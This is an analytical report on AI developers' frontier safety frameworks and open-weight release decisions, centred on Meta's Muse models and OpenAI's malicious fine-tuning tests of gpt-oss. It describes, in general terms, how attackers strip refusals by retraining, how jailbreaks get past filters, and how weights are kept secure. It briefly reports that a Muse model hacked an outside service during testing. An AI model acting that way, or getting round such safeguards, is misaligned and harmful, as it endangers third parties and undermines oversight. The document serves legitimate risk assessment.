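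OpenAI's rules for its top level are less settled. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, for hacking, and needed stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May it had also added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements, but it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

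Anthropic has moved further from a fixed rule. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. It arranged those measures into numbered AI Safety Levels, each with one standard for deployment and another for security. In the October 2024 edition, Anthropic (2024) applied level 2 to its models at the time and level 3 to models with riskier abilities, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons.

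Anthropic's plans for the level 3 deployment standard, which it described as non-binding, show how much such a standard can depend on running the service. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers:

1. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards to the kind of customer, and vets partners who need looser ones.
2. Separate models called classifiers check questions and answers as they pass through.
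3. Slower monitoring looks at conversations afterwards in more detail.
4. Staff respond to new jailbreaks, for example by retraining the classifiers.

None of these would protect a copy on someone else's computer.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The company now publishes roadmaps with safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions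 are evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but they do not turn the new policy into a rule like the one in version 2.2, so the second premise fits the older text better.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, follows the premise more closely. Under the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind would make a model that had reached one of these levels generally available only after an internal governance body had accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. The September 2025 revision kept this kind of review for external launches. A safety case can in principle cover any form of release, but one for published weights could not rely on controls that Google DeepMind operates itself.

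Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow release above a threshold only if safeguards are adequate, and each lets people inside the company judge what is adequate. None of the three specifically requires filters or account bans, so an open-weight model could pass if the company had good evidence that it was safe without them.

### Protecting weights and publishing them

The frameworks also require weight security, which is harder to reconcile with open release because publishing the weights gives everyone the access that security is meant to prevent. Developers guard the weights of a dangerous model because a thief could run it without filters or monitoring and train away its refusals. Google DeepMind gave this reason in February 2025 when it explained why it recommends a level of protection against theft for each of its capability levels.

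Meta requires heightened access controls on the weights of any high or critical model to prevent tampering or theft, though for critical models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The security measures "depend on the deployment strategy" only at the moderate level, where they can easily accommodate a public download. Meta bases these measures on the level it assigned before safeguards, and repeats in its change log that they are in proportion to the threshold. Read literally, this means that if a model starts out high and safeguards bring its risk down to moderate, Meta would have to keep restricting access to weights it had just judged safe enough to publish.

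At the High level, OpenAI asks for layered defences, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and outside audits. It does not explain what happens to these controls when it publishes a model's weights. In one place it requires security controls for High models "as they are developed", which suggests that the duty could end at release, but in the appendix it calls the same controls essential for managing risks from the deployment of such models.

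The problem is most serious for the category OpenAI calls AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. At the High level, OpenAI requires only security controls for this category. A company could argue that a published model's built-in safeguards against biological risk make up for losing control of the weights, but for self-improvement the framework lists no safeguards on use that could replace security.

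The requirement is demanding in practice. Anthropic planned to have several people authorise access to weights, grant that access only temporarily, and set out fake weights as bait for intruders. In November 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, partly to protect its weights better. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no security incident had prompted it. A company that delays training partly to protect its weights from theft could not easily publish weights of similar ability.

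The two duties can reasonably be read as compatible, because security rules exist to prevent *unauthorised* access, and a company that publishes its own model has authorised everyone. Even for a model the company intends to give away, the rules still have a purpose before publication, because the weights could leak before it has finished adding safeguards. The company may also have made more dangerous versions for testing, such as one without refusals or one with extra training in hacking, and it has to keep those secret permanently.

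This reading works only if the company has already shown that the published version is safe enough. Otherwise, calling the release "authorised" doesn't reduce the risk. Meta's section on biological risk includes theft of the weights among the ways a critical model could contribute to an attack before full deployment, and an attacker can do the same damage with published weights as with stolen ones.

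The weight-security rules therefore shouldn't add much of an obstacle once a model has passed a proper assessment as an open release, except where security is the only requirement. But neither Meta nor OpenAI has written down when the duty to protect the weights ends. Both could fix this by adding a sentence that ties the end of the duty to a separate assessment of the published model. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 does something similar by setting conditions for releasing the weights of its strongest models. Without such a sentence, a company could cite its security rules as grounds for refusing any open release above a threshold or treat them as irrelevant, depending on how cautious it is.

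### One model released two ways

The same rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose, for example, that Meta has trained a model that, with its refusals switched off, can guide people with limited training through complicated work on a known biological agent. Under version 2 of the framework, this ability substantially contributes to a threat scenario, so Meta rates the model high before safeguards. For simplicity, assume that the additional training Meta does before an open release doesn't change the rating.

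Meta now trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and considers whether to release it in Meta's own products, where filters check each question and answer, or to publish the weights. The percentages below, which are invented, show how often the model refuses or answers safely when someone asks for help with a biological weapon.

| Test | Hosted with filters | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
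| Ordinary requests | 97% | 85% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks | 82% | 45% |
| After an attacker retrains the model | Does not apply | 3% |

The hosted service does better on the first two tests because the filters catch some of what the model lets through. But the published model also meets Meta's illustrative minimums of 80% for ordinary requests and 40% under jailbreaks. If Meta looked only at those two results, it could approve both the hosted service and the published model.

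The two assessments differ at the third test. Users of the hosted service cannot retrain the model, so Meta does not have to consider that attack. It can also add monitoring and account bans, and take them into account when it judges whether the remaining unsafe answers matter. If it concludes that the residual risk is moderate, it can launch the service. For the published weights, Meta has to consider attackers who retrain the model, which removes almost all the refusals. The residual risk is then close to what it was before Meta added any safeguards, so the model stays in the high-risk category and Meta is not allowed to publish it.

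OpenAI's framework would lead to a similar result. OpenAI could defend the hosted version with refusals and monitoring, but for the published version it would have to claim that attackers cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, and the 3% figure would contradict that.

Meta could try two ways to change the outcome for the published version. It could remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, so that even a copy retrained not to refuse would give little useful help. Or it could produce evidence that obstacles outside the model, such as the need for materials and a laboratory, would still stop the people in the threat scenario. The second argument would need good evidence, because Meta had already rated the model high on the basis of that scenario.

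Meta might also launch the hosted version first and decide a year later to publish the weights. Under the framework, approval of the hosted version would not cover the open release. Meta gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that requires it to update its published report on the model's risks. The new report could not rely on the 97% and 82% figures from the hosted service, because both depended on filters that would no longer be there.

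## What Meta released and withheld under its framework

The frameworks leave much to a company's judgement, so the evidence must come partly from companies' decisions. Meta's record is especially useful because it had published the weights of its Llama models and then, in about six months of 2026, kept some new models closed and published others. A threshold explains why a model stayed closed only if Meta would otherwise have published it, so the timing and Meta's stated reasons matter as much as the ratings.

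| Model | Launch in 2026 | What Meta reported about risk | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Chemical and biological: probably high before safeguards | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Chemical and biological: high before safeguards. Cyber: high not ruled out | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Moderate or lower | Published at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August | Open version met the thresholds for release | Published on 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
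| Muse Spark 1.3 | By 2 September | Extensive safety testing | Undecided on 2 September |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Chemical and biological: high not ruled out before safeguards | Closed |

### Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. Meta kept the weights private, but Mark Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models. *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, still called Muse Spark a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy.

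Adnkronos' *Meta* and Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* both report that Meta stopped its open releases in 2025, when it reorganised its AI work. The later test results for Muse Spark therefore cannot have caused the initial halt, though they could have been a reason not to resume.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. Meta found that without safeguards the model probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risk. It rated the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower.

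Some of the tests behind the high rating measured scientific skill that could be used for either medicine or weapons. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus lab work, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). On a public set of questions about hazardous biology, the three models were within two points of each other. Muse Spark beat GPT-5.4 on questions about laboratory protocols (87.3% to 77.5%) but was worse than both rivals at using software for biological design. Meta gave no scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on these tests because that model refused too many questions.

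Other tests dealt with bottlenecks, the obstacles that would otherwise deter real attackers or make them fail. In these tests, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models it did not name.

| Bottleneck tests (score, %) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
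| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One of the open models equalled or beat Muse Spark on two of the three sets, so people could already download a model that was about as helpful at many of these steps. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, which is consistent with its 2026 framework, under which a model can be a material factor in an attack even if another model could do the same. Meta wrote that it could not rule out a material contribution to a threat scenario, which is a weaker claim than having demonstrated one.

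To reduce the risk to moderate, Meta made the service refuse dangerous and dual-use requests, added systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored behaviour over longer periods. The service refused 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of biological questions for which Meta's framework suggests a minimum refusal rate of 80%. It also refused 99.4% of requests about chemical agents. Meta measured both figures on the deployed system, so they include the effect of any protections outside the model itself.

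The model was easier to manipulate in other tests. An automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. An outside team also found a handful of jailbreaks. Meta patched most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch, but if it had released the weights, it could not have patched copies that people had already downloaded.

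Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for release in Meta AI. That conclusion would not have covered an open release. In its summary of the decision, Meta does not explain why it didn't publish the weights, or say that it considered doing so and found the risk too high.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, reportedly filled that gap in May, when he told Core Memory that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing". If the quotation is accurate, it is the most direct evidence linking the model's dangers to Meta's decision to withhold the weights. It does not establish which danger he meant, or whether Meta would have published the weights if the biological tests had gone better.

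### Muse Spark 1.1

Meta put Muse Spark 1.1 into its assistant in July and also offered it to outside developers through an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high rating for chemical and biological risk. Scores rose from 49.7% to 52.0% in virology and from 54.1% to 63.2% on a test of evading biosecurity screening. Meta judged that the new model was more capable but did not introduce a new kind of chemical or biological risk.

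The larger change was in hacking. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, well above the 75% mark at which Meta's framework calls for harder tests. Muse Spark 1.1 did worse on those tests. It scored 59.0% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On CyScenarioBench it scored 0.5%, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitGym it scored 0.8%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. Even so, Meta could not rule out that the model had reached the high level for cyberattacks.

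A real incident is also relevant to this rating. Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article attributes most of the blame to a supplier that had left test environments online with their safeguards disabled.

Meta focused its assessment on the API because outside developers can build their own agents on it. It treated the API's risk as an upper bound on the risk from all products that use the model. That bound would not have covered published weights. For some tests, Meta also used a version without refusal training, to find out what the model could do when it did not refuse. That version resembles a model whose refusals an attacker has removed, but not one the attacker has also trained on hacking or biology.

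Some of the safeguards for version 1.1 were designed specifically for the API, so Meta would have needed different ones to release the weights. The threshold is therefore a plausible reason for keeping the model closed. But Meta was also beginning to offer the model to developers, and publishing the weights would have let other companies compete with it by hosting the same model.

### Muse Glimmer

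Meta resumed open releases with Muse Glimmer on 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay on superintelligence for everyone. The model has 30 billion parameters, and Adnkronos reports that it can run on a laptop with a single graphics processor. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, using the larger model to train the smaller one, and published it under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use.

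According to the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* reproduces, Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, so the framework's thresholds did not apply to it. Meta assessed the model anyway as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

Meta tested Glimmer itself only for the chemical and biological rating. The model scored 37.0% on the virology test, between two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B (43.5%) and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B (33.7%). It scored below Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on all six science tests in the card. Meta reasoned that a model weaker than those already available was unlikely to enable new threats. The bottleneck tests also led to a rating of moderate or lower.

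Meta inferred Glimmer's other two ratings, for cyberattacks and loss of control, from those of Muse Spark 1.0. That model had been rated moderate or lower on both, and Glimmer is broadly weaker, so Meta gave it the same ratings. This is reasonable for the model as published. But when Meta set the earlier cyber rating, it also took account of the model's refusals and its own monitoring for misuse, and Meta cannot monitor a model on someone else's computer.

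Unsloth's copy of the card describes no test of a fine-tuned version, although Meta supplies the full-precision weights partly so that people can fine-tune them. Someone could make Glimmer more capable by training it on hacking exercises, and the card doesn't indicate by how much. Meta's framework calls for this kind of test before an open release, but only for the frontier models it covers.

Glimmer is therefore weak evidence about whether capability thresholds would rule out open-weight models. It shows that a company with thresholds can still publish a small model well behind the frontier, which few advocates of open models had doubted.

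### The weights of Muse Spark 1.2

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to publish the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. By 2 September it had launched version 1.3. The Next Web reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model. According to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), Meta also claims it matches and sometimes beats the leading Chinese ones.

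The release of version 1.2 is a much better test of the thresholds than Glimmer. The announcement gives no rating for it before safeguards, but version 1.1 was at the high level for chemical and biological risk at that stage. Unless the model became less capable in biology between versions, 1.2 was over the threshold too.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the model additional safety training, evaluated it for the most severe risks, found "strong safeguards" in the categories it measured, and concluded that the model met the thresholds for release in Meta's framework. Meta added the training because people can modify open-weight models, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

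That account leaves out how well the safeguards resist removal. Under the framework Meta published in April, an assessment for open release has to consider attackers who retrain the model. Meta does not say in the announcement whether it tested a retrained copy. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

The omission matters. If the additional safety training mainly taught the model to refuse more reliably, it would do little against someone who retrains the model before misusing it. PyTorch offered retraining tools on the day of the release, and attackers could use them too.

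It is also unclear whether Meta applied the same rules as before. The reports on Muse Spark and version 1.1, and the card for Glimmer, refer to the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but in October Meta referred to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. A model that passed in October may have met a different standard from the one Meta used in July. The new name does not necessarily mean weaker thresholds, and the board review Zuckerberg announced in August might even make the process stricter. Outsiders would need to compare the two texts to know whether the safeguards had improved or the requirements had changed.

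### Safety, commerce and strategy

Meta's open and closed models should have different risk ratings if the threshold alone decided which models' weights it published. Glimmer and the first two versions of Muse Spark fit that pattern, but the October releases are harder to reconcile with it. On 12 October Meta launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out the high risk level for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower afterwards. Meta had reached almost the same conclusion about these risks in Muse Spark 1.1, and on 15 October it published the weights of that model's successor.

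The Wonder models might still be more dangerous than version 1.2 once someone has retrained them, and they are certainly more capable. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the…* gives Muse Wonder Full a score of 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Meta says Muse Wonder Full improved on Muse Spark 1.3 by more than the trend in the Spark models would have predicted.

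*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang described a simpler policy, under which Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Unlike a capability threshold, this rule ranks a model against Meta's other models, so an old flagship can become eligible for release when a better one replaces it, even if the old one is no less dangerous than before. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, version 1.3 and the Wonder models had already overtaken it.

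Commercial strategy explains much of the timing. Llama had fallen behind the rest of the industry, and ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg then pushed Meta to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed. Meanwhile, Chinese developers came to dominate open-weight models. When Meta returned to open releases, it could gain attention and users in a market where American companies were weak, while keeping its newest models for its own products.

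The licence for Muse Spark Open also protects Meta's business. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before offering the model as a service. This limits competition from cloud companies but does nothing to prevent biological misuse. Glimmer, which is too small to compete with Meta's main products, has no such condition.

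None of this means Meta invented the risks. A high rating committed the company to building safeguards and defending them in public. Meta still gave Muse Spark that rating, even though an unnamed open model did about as well on two of the three bottleneck sets. The accusation that Meta described a commercial choice as a safety decision fits Wang's remarks better than it fits the safety reports, whose summaries do not use the ratings to justify keeping the weights private. Even Wang's October explanation, as Kitson reports it, cited performance as well as security.

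European law is a weaker explanation. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but The Next Web points out that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a class it expects to include a frontier release. The rule does not stop Meta from publishing the weights of version 1.3, but it removes one incentive, because publishing them would probably not have exempted Meta from any of those duties.

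The order of events somewhat supports the suspicion that strategy overrode the threshold. Meta promised the 1.2 weights only a month after it rated version 1.1 high for chemical and biological risk, and two months before it announced that the open version had passed. A public promise like that puts pressure on the people who have to approve the release. But Meta took more than nine weeks to deliver weights it had promised within weeks. It may have spent some of that time on the additional safety training, in which case the framework delayed the release and changed what Meta published.

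Meta may also have judged that the release would add little danger because others had already published comparable models. In the Glimmer card, Kimi K3 scores 58.9% on a molecular biology test and 59.6% on one about human pathogens. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 gives 53.2% and 61.9% for the same tests. Meta may not have run them under identical conditions, but the scores suggest that a model with similar biological knowledge was already available to download. Meta did not make this argument in its announcement. The argument would not have been enough to justify publishing a high-risk model under Meta's April framework, although it might be under a later one.

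On this evidence, Meta probably chose when to close and reopen its models for strategic reasons, while the framework affected the safeguards it added and perhaps how long it waited. If Meta's account of the October release is right, adequate safeguards survived publication, so the third premise is false for at least one large model. If retraining easily removes those safeguards, this case does not count against the third premise, but the second did not hold in practice, because Meta published a model that was probably over a threshold without adequate protection. Tests on retrained copies could distinguish the two cases, and OpenAI had already run such tests on gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025.

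## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two gpt-oss language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and scores close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, on general tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that in July OpenAI had postponed the release for more safety testing.

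Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as the company could make it, then checked whether the result crossed the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. This worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, is a way to estimate how dangerous other people could make a model once they have its weights.

### Why the published version is the wrong one to test

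Developers of open models had usually estimated the harm from a release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on its gpt-oss fine-tuning tests, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They think refusal rates are useful, but object that these tests study only the released version of the model, which an attacker can change. The attacker can train the model to stop refusing, and can also train it to be better at the dangerous subject.

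OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for tests that cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". OpenAI has to run these tests before release because it cannot add protections afterward.

The researchers retrained only the larger gpt-oss model, and only in two of the framework's three risk areas, biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. The model had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks. In OpenAI's ordinary tests of those skills, it still scored below the company's closed models o3 and o4-mini.

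### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues based their worst case on an assumed attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data, and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The attacker can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

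This attacker sounds more like a state programme or a rich criminal group than a lone amateur. They are also closer to being able to build their own model than they first appear. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The main obstacles would presumably be the know-how, the data and the cost of the experiments that come before a successful training run.

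OpenAI's researchers had an advantage few attackers would have, because they used the company's own reinforcement-learning software, the same system that produced its reasoning models. But they didn't cover every route to a dangerous model. METR points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider, for instance, a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and publishes the new weights, which somebody else then misuses. This scenario is realistic because people who work with open models routinely build on each other's versions.

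Eric Wallace, the paper's lead author, described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the model card, however, OpenAI describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds on the model's ability, because better tools or techniques could raise them. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the researchers probably pushed the model harder than most attackers could in 2025, but they could only use the methods they had, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

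### Removing the refusals

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests and to withstand common jailbreaks. Its researchers then used further reinforcement learning to undo this. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model performed as well as before on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI already made similar versions of its closed models, including ChatGPT agent, for internal testing.

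Outsiders soon did something similar to the published model. Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. OpenAI could not rely on refusals to justify publishing the model, so its case depended on how capable the model would be without them.

### Biology

For biology, the researchers removed the model's refusals and trained it to use a web browser, since OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved scores on biological risk tests. They used public and internal sets of biology questions, along with exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably have lacked the expertise to assemble some of this material.

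They then gave the model four internal tests. Most of the questions were harmless proxies for skills someone would need to make a weapon. The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | What it measures | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Accuracy of detailed written answers | About 20% | Above the experts; within error of the three open rivals |
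| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how that specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two expert scores; similar to o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding faults in published lab protocols | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both expert scores and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding faults in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3; above the open rivals |

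The 80th percentile is the score that four out of five experts do not beat. The consensus score on the tacit-knowledge test is based on the experts' most common answer to each question.

On the long-form questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts, so testing the released version can be very misleading. On other tests, the gains partly reflected real improvements in biology. The retrained model remained weakest at the practical task of working out why an experiment had gone wrong, and it did not match the experts at debugging protocols even after training aimed at that skill.

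The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a closed model, a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. In the paper, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. In the model card, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge and both protocol tests. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference means little when some of the 95% intervals are several points wide. TroubleshootingBench compared models and experts on 52 questions, so each question is worth almost two points.

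SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well on these as o3, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and probed the model by hand, and concluded that gpt-oss was still less reliable than o3 and showed less depth. OpenAI's own tests therefore support the claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 more clearly than SecureBio's automated tests do.

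The researchers checked whether they had missed easy ways to raise the scores. They had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't help. They also tested whether gpt-oss scored lower because OpenAI had roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in its original training data. They compared it with o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction, after training both models to stop refusing. The two performed about equally well on biology.

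Wallace and colleagues take this to mean that reducing the biology data had not made the model much safer, but also that attackers might not gain much from restoring that data. They are cautious about the second point, and list further training on the removed documents as one of the things that could still produce a more dangerous model.

### Hacking

The researchers used capture-the-flag exercises to train gpt-oss for cyberattacks. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The researchers put the model in an agentic coding environment, an isolated computer where it could type commands, read the results and decide what to do next. It had standard security tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

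The researchers trained the model on 264 exercises that were rated high-school or college level or had no assigned difficulty. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test, so that the model couldn't do well by remembering them. They also tested it in five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps to complete an attack.

OpenAI scored the exercises by pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. On the professional set, the specially trained model came three percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five network attacks unaided. The paper suggests that hints made some difference, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model completed an attack even with hints.

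Wallace and colleagues label their published error ranges 95% intervals, but they describe taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of resampled scores, which would normally give a 90% interval. True 95% intervals would be a little wider, making the small gain from fine-tuning look even less certain.

The training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises, and browsing hardly helped with them. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something helpful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, using tools badly or giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, so further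 training on hacking exercises had limited room to help.

The researchers tried other methods, such as training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions or having it choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also just keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model often fails the same exercise for the same reason each time. To account for this, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

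pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where α measures how much new information each attempt brings. With α equal to 1, the attempts are independent. Below 1, repetition helps less. For example, a model with a 5% chance per attempt would need about 27 independent attempts to have a 75% chance of success. If α were 0.5, it would need about 730.

A rough extrapolation from the fitted curve suggests that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional exercises. The paper's interpretation is sensible: someone searching open-source code for weaknesses on their own computer could tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

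### The two findings behind the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning. In deciding to release the model, OpenAI took into account that the fine-tuned version performed worse than o3, which it had already placed below High, and that gpt-oss added little to what people could do with existing open models.

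The comparison with o3 is persuasive for hacking, because every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 or about the same, and OpenAI considered o3 well below High. The margin was much smaller for biology. METR notes that o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July. Since gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's automated tests, a modest improvement might have changed the decision.

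To judge what the release would add, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, although by small margins on several tests. On TroubleshootingBench, its lead was statistically significant even before fine-tuning. When the released version of gpt-oss had no browser, another open model did as well or nearly as well on most tests. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that existing open models in their default state came close even to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests.

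The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, so the comparison tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss adds. For example, if gpt-oss scores 50 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 45 without it, gpt-oss appears to add five points. But if the same training would raise the rival to 52, an attacker already has a better option and gpt-oss adds nothing on that test. This bias strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, but it also means the scores may understate how dangerous the existing open models already were.

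In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues write that their paper does not make the final determination of risk, which also depends on threat models and available safeguards. They say in the abstract that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The ICLR version replaces that statement with the judgement that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

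### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit the account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, but it says the process did not change its conclusions.

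OpenAI first gave METR a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run. The trial run used o4-mini, so the results METR saw at this stage were not from gpt-oss. METR and the other reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting, which lasted an hour according to the model card.

OpenAI limited the review to suggestions for drawing out dangerous abilities or for additional tests. Each suggestion had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, most of them about the training and the tests, and marked six as highly urgent. It also asked for three pieces of information and suggested one low-priority safeguard.

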